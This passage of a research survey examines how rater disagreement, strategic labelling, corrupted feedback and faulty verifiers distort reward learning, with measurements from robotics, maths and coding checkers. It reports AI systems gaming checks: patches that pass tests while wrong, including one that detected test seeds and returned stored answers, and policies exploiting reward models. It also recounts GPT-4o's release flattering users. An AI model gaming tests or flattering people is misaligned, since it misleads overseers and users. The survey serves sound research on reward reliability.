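Now fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to all the labels, with every pair equally common. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

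$$\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$. In words, the fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. Add one half to both sides, as if each answer had also tied with itself. The left side is then $F(r_i)$, where $F(x) = \sum_j \sigma(x - r_j)$ is the same increasing function for every answer. So an answer with more wins always gets a higher reward.

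Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. On average, X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y wins (40 + 90)/2 = 65%, and Z wins 25%. The rewards fitted to these comparisons are about 1.03 for X, 1.17 for Y and 0 for Z. They rank the answers by average wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. An agent that maximises this reward will always give answer Y, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and this example comes from one of their proofs.

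Y wins only because Z, which hardly anyone wants, is among the options. Without Z, X would lead Y by 0.41. The outcome also depends on how often the designer shows each pair, and X wins if raters see X against Y more than one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds the same sensitivity when majority preferences form a cycle. This sensitivity can also be useful. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitable weights on the comparisons make the fitted ranking agree with the majority.

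It isn't obvious that the majority should win, though. X has the highest average value, 6, but it is the last choice of 40% of raters, while Y is nobody's last choice. Z is worth 2 to everyone, so a designer who cares most about the worst-off group would choose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a collective decision rule, whether or not the designer meant to choose one.

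Comparisons alone can't always identify the answer with the highest average value. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If those values were 1 and −3, the average would be −1, but the votes would still split evenly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such labels, however many it has. The ranking is correct if the differences between raters are independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

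### What filtering removes

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information has a benefit of −1 for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and 10 for the other 20%. The average benefit is 1.2, but four out of five labels favor leaving the information out.

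The reward model would steer the chatbot away from the grant even if the designer kept the labels from the 20%. Removing them as noise makes the remaining labels unanimous, which hides the disagreement. If the labels were kept, somebody could notice the split, find out who disagreed, and have the chatbot mention the grant to students who need it.

Keeping every label also has drawbacks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who contradict themselves must be wrong somewhere, so inconsistency is a better reason for removal than disagreement with the majority, which may simply reflect a different preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds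 that developers handle such choices in very different ways and often don't state their reasons.

### What the remedies assume

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates a separate confusion matrix for each rater without knowing the right answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the steps. Given a first guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, the method estimates each rater's error rates. It uses those rates to reweigh the votes, which gives a better guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the first chooses answer A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are

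$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4,$$

so A is probably right, despite the majority.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this to preference labels and discards pairs it classifies as ties. The method assumes that each comparison has one right answer and that raters err independently. If three raters favour long answers and a careful fourth rater doesn't, the method can mark the fourth as unreliable because the other three agree. It would treat the low-income students the same way on questions about the grant. The basic version also ignores how difficult each comparison is. An extension called GLAD accounts for this by multiplying a rater's ability by the item's easiness, so a rater of ability 2 is right 88% of the time at an easiness of 1 and 55% at 0.1.

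*Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This avoids inferring the quality of users' judgements from agreement, but it assumes that the generally better model is also better for each user.

To represent disagreement instead of resolving it, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a distribution of rewards. In one version, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ describes how much an answer is worth to different raters, and the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is

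$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of a model with a distribution of scores, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows.) They tried this on data in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of variation in reward that the answers themselves explained was 0.53, against 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each kind of label separately. The drop revealed the hidden mixture.

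They then scored each answer pessimistically, using the 1st percentile of its score distribution. On prompts written to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Their best model's pessimistic score did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But pessimistic scoring penalizes any disputed answer, whether or not it is harmful. It would penalize the admissions chatbot for mentioning the Pell Grant, because most users dislike that answer.

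A designer who knows which group each rater belongs to, and has enough labels from each group, can train a separate reward model for each one. That is sufficient if the agent can give each group its own answer. If everyone has to share one policy, the designer still has to choose between X, Y and Z. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about proposals to collect preferences by person or by group, and derives training objectives for several possible rules, including one that limits the harm to any group.

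### Raters who misreport

Raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it. In the example with three answers, the 60% who want X actually prefer Y to Z. If some of them, just over 10% of all raters, claim to prefer Z, then Y's share of wins falls below 60% and X gets the highest reward. They don't have to lie about X, and their false labels look like ordinary differences of taste.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies raters who each have their own reward function and want the final policy to suit them. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The paper shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that for one of them, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including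 the rater, cares about.

With $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a theorem about voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Welfare can be low in either case, because the fixed voter may want what everyone else hates and the two options may be worthless to everyone.

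The way around this is to accept a small incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward function to each rater separately and take the median weight on each feature instead of the mean. If five raters put weights of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 on politeness, and the last claims 100 instead, the mean jumps from 2.4 to 21.6 but the median stays at 2. With $n$ labels from each rater and $d$ features, the most a rater can gain by lying is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the labels cover the possible policies well and a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. The learned policy approaches the best one as raters and labels accumulate, but only if the median approaches the mean, which it doesn't when opinion is skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the mean is 1.2 but the median is −1.

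Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two rules that eliminate the incentive to misreport. One settles each question by a vote that ignores how strongly people feel. The other picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants, which in the three-answer example gives an average value of 4.64 instead of 6. Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists schemes that reward truthful reports even when nobody can check them, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

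Whoever assigns items to judges can also skew the result, even if every judge labels honestly. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of Alice, who tends to find health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to find political answers unsafe. Assigning Alice to health and Bob to politics produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse. They simulated this with recorded judgements of chatbot safety, changing only the assignments and keeping each person's workload, the number of judgements per item and the gender balance fixed. In one split of the data, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In another, it rose only from 0% to 5%. A method that searches for bad labels would not detect this manipulation, because the labels are honest. In a separate test on ratings of road hazards, fixing some assignments by a public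 rule reduced the effect.

### One corrupted fraction for every cause

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one reward function explains the uncorrupted labels and that an attacker may inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons in any way. It does not distinguish careless raters from malicious ones, and a guarantee against this attacker also covers careless raters who spoil the same share of labels.

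The method fits the reward model to the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the labels that the model explains best. To find these labels, it fits a model, drops the least probable labels, refits on the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. When the data don't cover every combination of features, the method also keeps a set of plausible reward functions and chooses a policy pessimistically over that set.

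How much reward the policy loses depends on the data's coverage. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, the loss is nearly proportional to the corrupted fraction $\epsilon$. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ or $\epsilon^{1/4}$. With 1% corruption, these three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring other factors. As with any fixed rate of adversarial corruption, more data doesn't remove the loss.

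Mandal and colleagues' method gives a guarantee without requiring the designer to know why labels are wrong, but it is less accurate when the errors are simple. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, a model that allows for this recovers the true gap between two answers as labels accumulate, while their guarantee still permits an error of order $\epsilon$. Trimming can also distort the estimate when every label is honest, because honest raters sometimes choose the worse of two close answers. With 73 honest votes against 27 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method drops 10 of the 27, and the fitted gap rises from 1.0 to about 1.5.

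The guarantee also gives strategic raters no incentive to report honestly. If ten raters supply equal numbers of labels, a single rater who misreports can corrupt up to a tenth of the data. A bias that all raters share can use up even more of the corruption that the guarantee tolerates. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for length changes about 12% of the labels between equally good answers.

Assuming a single reward function does the most harm when raters want different things. If low-income students make up 20% of the raters, trimming the labels about the Pell Grant with $\epsilon = 0.2$ removes exactly those students' labels. The labels would look the same if the students had misread the question, so the designer has to know who the raters are to tell whether trimming removed mistakes or labels that reflected people's needs.

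## Measurements of sensors, verifiers and human raters in use

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) reports error rates for two programs that judged whether a robot had folded a sock, a check the robot needed to learn the task without supervision. A script that used features such as the object's shape and area accepted about 20% of failures and rejected about 20% of successes. A classifier trained on 200 human demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts still had an error rate of about 15%.

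Such a script rewards fewer failures as the robot improves. If the robot folds 10 socks in 100 attempts, the script rewards 8 successes and 18 failures, so more than two-thirds of the rewards are for failures. Once the robot folds 90 in 100, the same script rewards 72 successes and 2 failures.

### Success detectors on robots

Many newer systems judge whether a robot succeeded by giving the instruction and a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them from physical robots. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully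 in its hole, no detector scored above 0.60.

These scores may even be too high. For three of the collections, Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts that the original labels marked as partly or nearly successful, which a detector in use would also have to judge.

A detector can have high accuracy and still be useless if most of the test cases belong to one class. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to find robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On 30 failures and 30 successes, it labeled all of the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

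Other detectors lean towards success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the two best, and found that it tended to resolve doubt in the robot's favour. In one attempt, the gripper never closed on some grapes. One camera made the grapes look held, two others showed them still on the table, and the model answered "success". The human rater in OpenAI's 2017 experiment fell for much the same illusion, but with only one view. (The researchers followed no fixed protocol in this reading, so it gives an impression of the errors and not a rate.)

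Detectors do much better on the robots and scenes they were built for. *AutoEval* (2025) trains a classifier for each scene on about 1,000 hand-labelled images, retrains it on its mistakes if necessary, and uses it only if its accuracy exceeds 95%. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from one type of robot arm, but mixed results in unfamiliar settings. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), two people independently labelled 90 moments from tasks on three robots, and a detector judged 84 of them correctly (93.3%). With a sample that small, the true figure could be from about 86% to 97%.

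Another common measure is the probability that a reward model scores a random success above a random failure. *TOPReward* (2026) reports 0.965 on 279 attempts by physical robots. This measure can also be high when the reward model handles the failures that matter badly. In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, the overall figure was 0.85 before training began. When they compared successes only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. Those attempts were about 17% of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

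The policy then learned to open the wrong drawer, and the comparison runs show that the reward was responsible. On the physical robot, policies trained on the reward model chose the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, against 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) had already warned that a policy can exploit a classifier by reaching states that are unlike the classifier's training data and are wrongly labeled as successes.

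Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that researchers rarely report both a verifier's accuracy and its effect on training. A verifier's accuracy on existing recordings may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on recordings produced by a policy trained with it.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

For mathematics questions, the verifier is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems. A widely used checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the right format. Two other language models marked these again, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. A manual review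 of 200 of them found one mistake.

The model wrote about a million answers in all, and the checker accepted most of them. If nearly all of those were right, the checker rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. The 38.5% figure is not the share of correct answers that the checker rejects.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they recognised only 86% of right answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder dataset. The checkers also performed worse as the models writing the answers became more capable. The study used GPT-4o's marks as the reference, and these agreed closely with human marks on a sample of 1,000.

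Many verifier errors have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's errors, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed about half the time. Language models don't produce these rewrites as often as Xin did, so the figures can't serve as error rates for training. Xu and colleagues examined real answers and found that the most common cause of errors was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting.

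One of Xin's checkers also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the right answer was smaller. Its average error rate on these tests was 16%, but the rate for any single question was either 0% or 100%. The same checker crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites, but every verdict it gave on them was correct.

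Rejections of correct answers build up during training because the model answers the same problems many times. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems, and by the end the checker had rejected at least one correct answer to about half of them.

### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject right ones

A code verifier runs a program against a set of tests. The tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, has about 3 tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi ran sampled programs against both sets and found that the original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject. On inspection, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

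Tests in larger software projects can also accept wrong code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the project's tests decide whether it works. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write wrong patches that would still pass. It succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Its patches passed on three more tasks, but those turned out to be correct fixes. A stronger model succeeded on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives 28.5%, from an earlier version of the study.

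A deliberate attack shows what the tests would accept but not how often wrong patches pass in practice, so Rajan also examined patches that had been used to train a coding model. All of them had passed their tests. Of 873 that differed in wording from the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as the order of a list. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Combining its verdicts with a second model's gives between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on the method. In two other training sets, the share judged wrong was 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, but some of the patches are hard to justify. For example, one detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table.

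Tests from programming contests, which are carefully written to catch wrong programs, let fewer of them through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired programs that had passed such tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that only 4 were wrong.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). But the developers first had to remove or revise new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests accepted only one way of fixing the problem. Language models are worse at avoiding this error. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote rejected the correct fix.

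The original tests can also be too strict. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that 93 people reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests; 500 tasks remained in the benchmark. OpenAI later had engineers re-examine 138 of those 500, chosen because models had solved them inconsistently. Rajan reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, even though they had already passed one human review. Because of how the 138 were chosen, this rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks. OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are broken.

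### Judges that share their mistakes

When a task has no simple answer to compare against, a language model can grade the response. These judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which in another test accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

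The table applies the random-flip formula, which has a factor of one minus the sum of the two error rates, to these verifiers and the sock script.

| Verifier | Wrong outcomes accepted | Correct outcomes rejected | Factor | Data needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script for folded socks | about 20% | about 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
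| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.9 |

The last column is too optimistic if the agent can learn what triggers an error, and for some judges the triggers are simple. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the "answer" was only a punctuation mark or a phrase that might begin a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the questions are. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

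Several judges could correct one another if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and a majority vote of 100 people supplied the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\phi = 0.391$. For $k$ judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

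$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither weighting judges by their accuracy nor Dawid and Skene's method, which weights raters by their estimated reliability, closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli also tested the models on choosing the better of two answers, the kind of judgement that a preference label records, and found that the nine votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

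Robot detectors also make some of the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it each misjudge about a quarter of attempts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of attempts, but the overlap that Navasardyan and colleagues measured implies about 11%. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone.

Errors also cluster within a question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on eight answers to the same question. By Kohli's formula, eight such marks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Part of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. Even so, a method that assumes independent errors will overestimate how much averaging over the eight answers helps.

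### What human labels get wrong

Most of these measurements use human labels as the truth, but those labels contain errors, some of them factual. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong. In HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong. In robotics, Wan and colleagues found that researchers report a verifier's agreement with a person far more often than the person's error rate.

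People can disagree on questions of judgement without anyone being careless. In Kohli's data, all 100 people gave the same answer on some items, and on others they split almost evenly between the three options. An even split could come from an ambiguous sentence, inattentive raters or both, and one vote per person isn't enough to determine which. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves because repeating questions makes it possible to separate these causes. The splits also complicate Kohli's results, because a model that disagrees with 51 of the 100 people counts as wrong.

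Human raters' disagreements with the majority overlapped less than the language models' did. On Kohli's three datasets, the human raters were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes, and the language models to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5. Adding human raters therefore provides more independent information than adding language models, at least on tasks like these.

### Tampering and sincere votes

None of these audits checked for people trying to corrupt a reward, and there is little evidence of such tampering in deployed systems. The click-fraud measurements concern advertising, and Hillel and colleagues themselves staged the single-user attack on a language model.

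Feedback buttons can also mislead training when users vote sincerely, as they did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In that update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included an extra reward based on users' votes, and others involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off" in hands-on testing, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the model.

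The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People who reward agreeable answers in training will probably approve of them again in a trial. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each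 release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the votes. OpenAI attributed it to the combination of changes, but called this an early assessment. OpenAI had also seen memory make the problem worse in some cases. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without each change.

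## Experiments on games and simulated robots

In a simulator, researchers can train otherwise identical agents on accurate and on corrupted rewards, then score both on the true reward, which remains available. Most of these experiments use a few standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole. In Pendulum, it has to keep a rod upright, and its reward rises towards zero as the rod gets closer to upright. The Atari tasks are old video games that the agent plays from the screen image. MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose standard robots include Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat running robot) and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target).

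### Testing the surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues added noise to the rewards in CartPole, Pendulum and seven Atari games. They compared agents trained on the noisy rewards with agents trained on surrogate rewards, which correct each reading so that it is right on average. One version used the true confusion matrix, and the other estimated it by majority vote. The table gives the average CartPole scores, out of 200, when 10%, 30% or 70% of the +1 rewards turn into −1. CEM tries many variants of a policy and keeps the best, while the other algorithms estimate the return of each action.

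| Algorithm | Uncorrected, 10% | Uncorrected, 30% | Uncorrected, 70% | Known matrix, 70% | Estimated matrix, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| CEM | 98.1 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 | 12.6 | 151.4 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |
| DDQN | 187.8 | 168.6 | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

At 30% noise, a step still earns an average reward of 0.4, so balancing the pole remains the agent's best strategy, and every algorithm except CEM still performs well. At 70% noise, the average reward is negative and scores fall sharply. The correction restores them to roughly their level at 10% noise.

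CartPole is an easy test of the correction. The true reward is +1 at every step, so an agent could ignore its reward signal, assume +1 per step and do as well as one with a perfect sensor. The correction only has to make the average reward positive again, without recovering any difference between good and bad situations.

The results for the estimated matrix are also puzzling, because the majority rule alone can't explain them. If 70% of the readings are −1, a majority vote takes −1 as the true reward of every step, and a correction based on that estimate makes the average reward −1. The agent should then learn to drop the pole, as the uncorrected agents did.

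Wang and colleagues also trained agents on averages of past rewards without removing the bias. These agents generally failed to find the best policy, as the theory predicts when the average error isn't zero. Agents that averaged their surrogate rewards often learned faster or scored higher than agents that used surrogate rewards without averaging, especially when the noise was heavy.

Pendulum is a better test because its reward depends on the state. Wang and colleagues divided the reward range into 17 intervals and varied the noise weight, which measures how much of the reward the noise scrambles. At a weight of 0.7, an algorithm called NAF scored −7.35 on noisy rewards and −2.26 on rewards corrected with the known matrix. Even at a weight of 0.1, the correction raised its score from −4.48 to −0.89. The correction helped another algorithm, DDPG, less, raising its score from −1.23 to −1.03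 at a weight of 0.3. But DDPG was tested with simpler noise, which could turn each reward level into only one other level, while NAF's noise could turn it into any other. The noise may therefore explain the difference between the two algorithms.

The agents learned to play the Atari games with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy directly in small steps. The table shows their scores in five games.

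| Game | Uncorrected, 0.1 | Estimated matrix, 0.1 | Uncorrected, 0.3 | Known matrix, 0.3 | Estimated matrix, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 2,844 | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 5,515 | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 5,669 | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 2,295 | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 2,334 | 409 | 728 | 262 |

Wang and colleagues report that the estimated correction improved the average score by 84.6% at a weight of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3. These figures compare total scores across the five games, so games with large scores count for more. At 0.3, Carnival accounts for 70% of the improvement, and the other four games together improve by only 29%. Seaquest's score falls by more than a third. It rises with the known matrix, so a bad estimate of the matrix may have caused the fall, but each score comes from about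 three training runs, so it could also be chance. At 0.7 the reported improvement is 649%, mainly because the uncorrected agents learned so little, scoring zero in Seaquest.

### A critic that predicts the reward

The surrogate reward depends only on the reading. If a robot reads a reward of 0 in a situation that has produced a reward of 1 a hundred times before, the method corrects that 0 the same way it corrects any other. Chen and colleagues also use the situation, through a distributional reward critic, a neural network that learns which rewards are likely in each situation.

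Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, split into five intervals of width 2, and the true reward is 4.7, in the third interval. The noise sometimes shifts a reward by a whole number of intervals, so the agent may receive 8.7, in the fifth. The critic takes the state, the action and the next state, and gives a probability for each interval. If the third interval is the most likely, the method shifts the reward down two intervals, and the agent trains on the resulting 4.7. The shift keeps the reward's position within its interval, which would be lost if the method used the interval's midpoint, 5, instead.

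The critic learns from the noisy readings themselves. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the interval that was observed. This loss ignores the order of the intervals. Chen and colleagues use what they call ordinal cross-entropy, which multiplies the usual loss by

$$1+\frac{|\hat y-\tilde y|}{n-1},$$

where $\hat y$ is the number of the interval that the critic rates most likely, $\tilde y$ is the number of the observed one, and $n$ is the number of intervals. With five intervals, a reading one interval away from the prediction counts 1.25 times as much as a match, and a reading four intervals away counts twice as much.

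The extra weight helps the critic recognise rewards that are still rare. A HalfCheetah episode runs to its full length however badly the robot moves, so the early data contain very few good rewards, and a critic trained with ordinary cross-entropy tends to assign every reward to the most common interval. Across noise levels, agents averaged 852 on HalfCheetah with that critic and 2,127 with the ordinal version. The difference was smaller on Hopper (2,199 against 2,678), where an episode ends as soon as the robot is in an unhealthy position.

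The method also needs the right number of intervals. If the critic in the example used four intervals of width 2.5, the readings 4.7 and 8.7 would be two intervals apart, so it would subtract 5 and get 3.7. Ten intervals of width 1 would give 4.7 again, because ten is a multiple of five, but each interval would then have fewer examples to learn from. The best choice is the number of intervals in the noise, which a designer won't normally know.

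The critic's loss can help determine how many intervals to use. Suppose the noise leaves a reward unchanged 80% of the time and moves it to each of two other intervals 10% of the time. Even a perfect critic then has an average cross-entropy of 0.64, because it can't predict which of the three will occur. If the intervals are so wide that the true reward shares one with a wrong reward, the critic has less to predict and its loss falls to 0.33. If the intervals are narrower than necessary, the extra ones stay empty and the loss remains 0.64. So the loss rises with the number of intervals up to the right number, then levels off. The general version of the method trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and selects one by a vote based on their losses.

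This version also has to estimate the range of possible rewards. It uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards observed in the latest 20 rounds of training and discards older ones. When Chen and colleagues kept every past reward instead, the many poor rewards from early training lowered the top of the estimated range, and the HalfCheetah score without noise fell from 2,698 to 1,668.

### Beating a method that knows the matrix

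Chen and colleagues tested the critic on four MuJoCo robots with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and four noise levels, training 50 agents in each of the 48 settings. The version given the number of intervals had the best average score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 settings. The best competitor, the reward predictor from *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so in 11. The general version also did so in 44, but only against methods that likewise have no prior information about the noise.

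One competing method, the surrogate reward with the true confusion matrix, did well on Hopper and Reacher but did worse than uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

An agent that knows how often a sensor errs still can't tell which readings are wrong. Surrogate rewards are correct only on average, so the agent still has to average out the noise. A critic that has learned that a situation usually gives a reward of 1 can correct a stray 0 to a 1.

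Some of the critic's advantage may also come from an untuned setting in the surrogate method. The setting rescales the method's rewards, and its best value depends on the task and the noise. Chen and colleagues couldn't tune it without looking at the true rewards, so they left it at 1 on the MuJoCo robots.

The noise in these tests also suited the critic, which assumes that the most common reading is correct. At the highest noise level, 70% of rewards move to another interval. With six intervals, this leaves 30% of readings correct and an average of 14% in each wrong interval, so the correct reading is usually still the most common.

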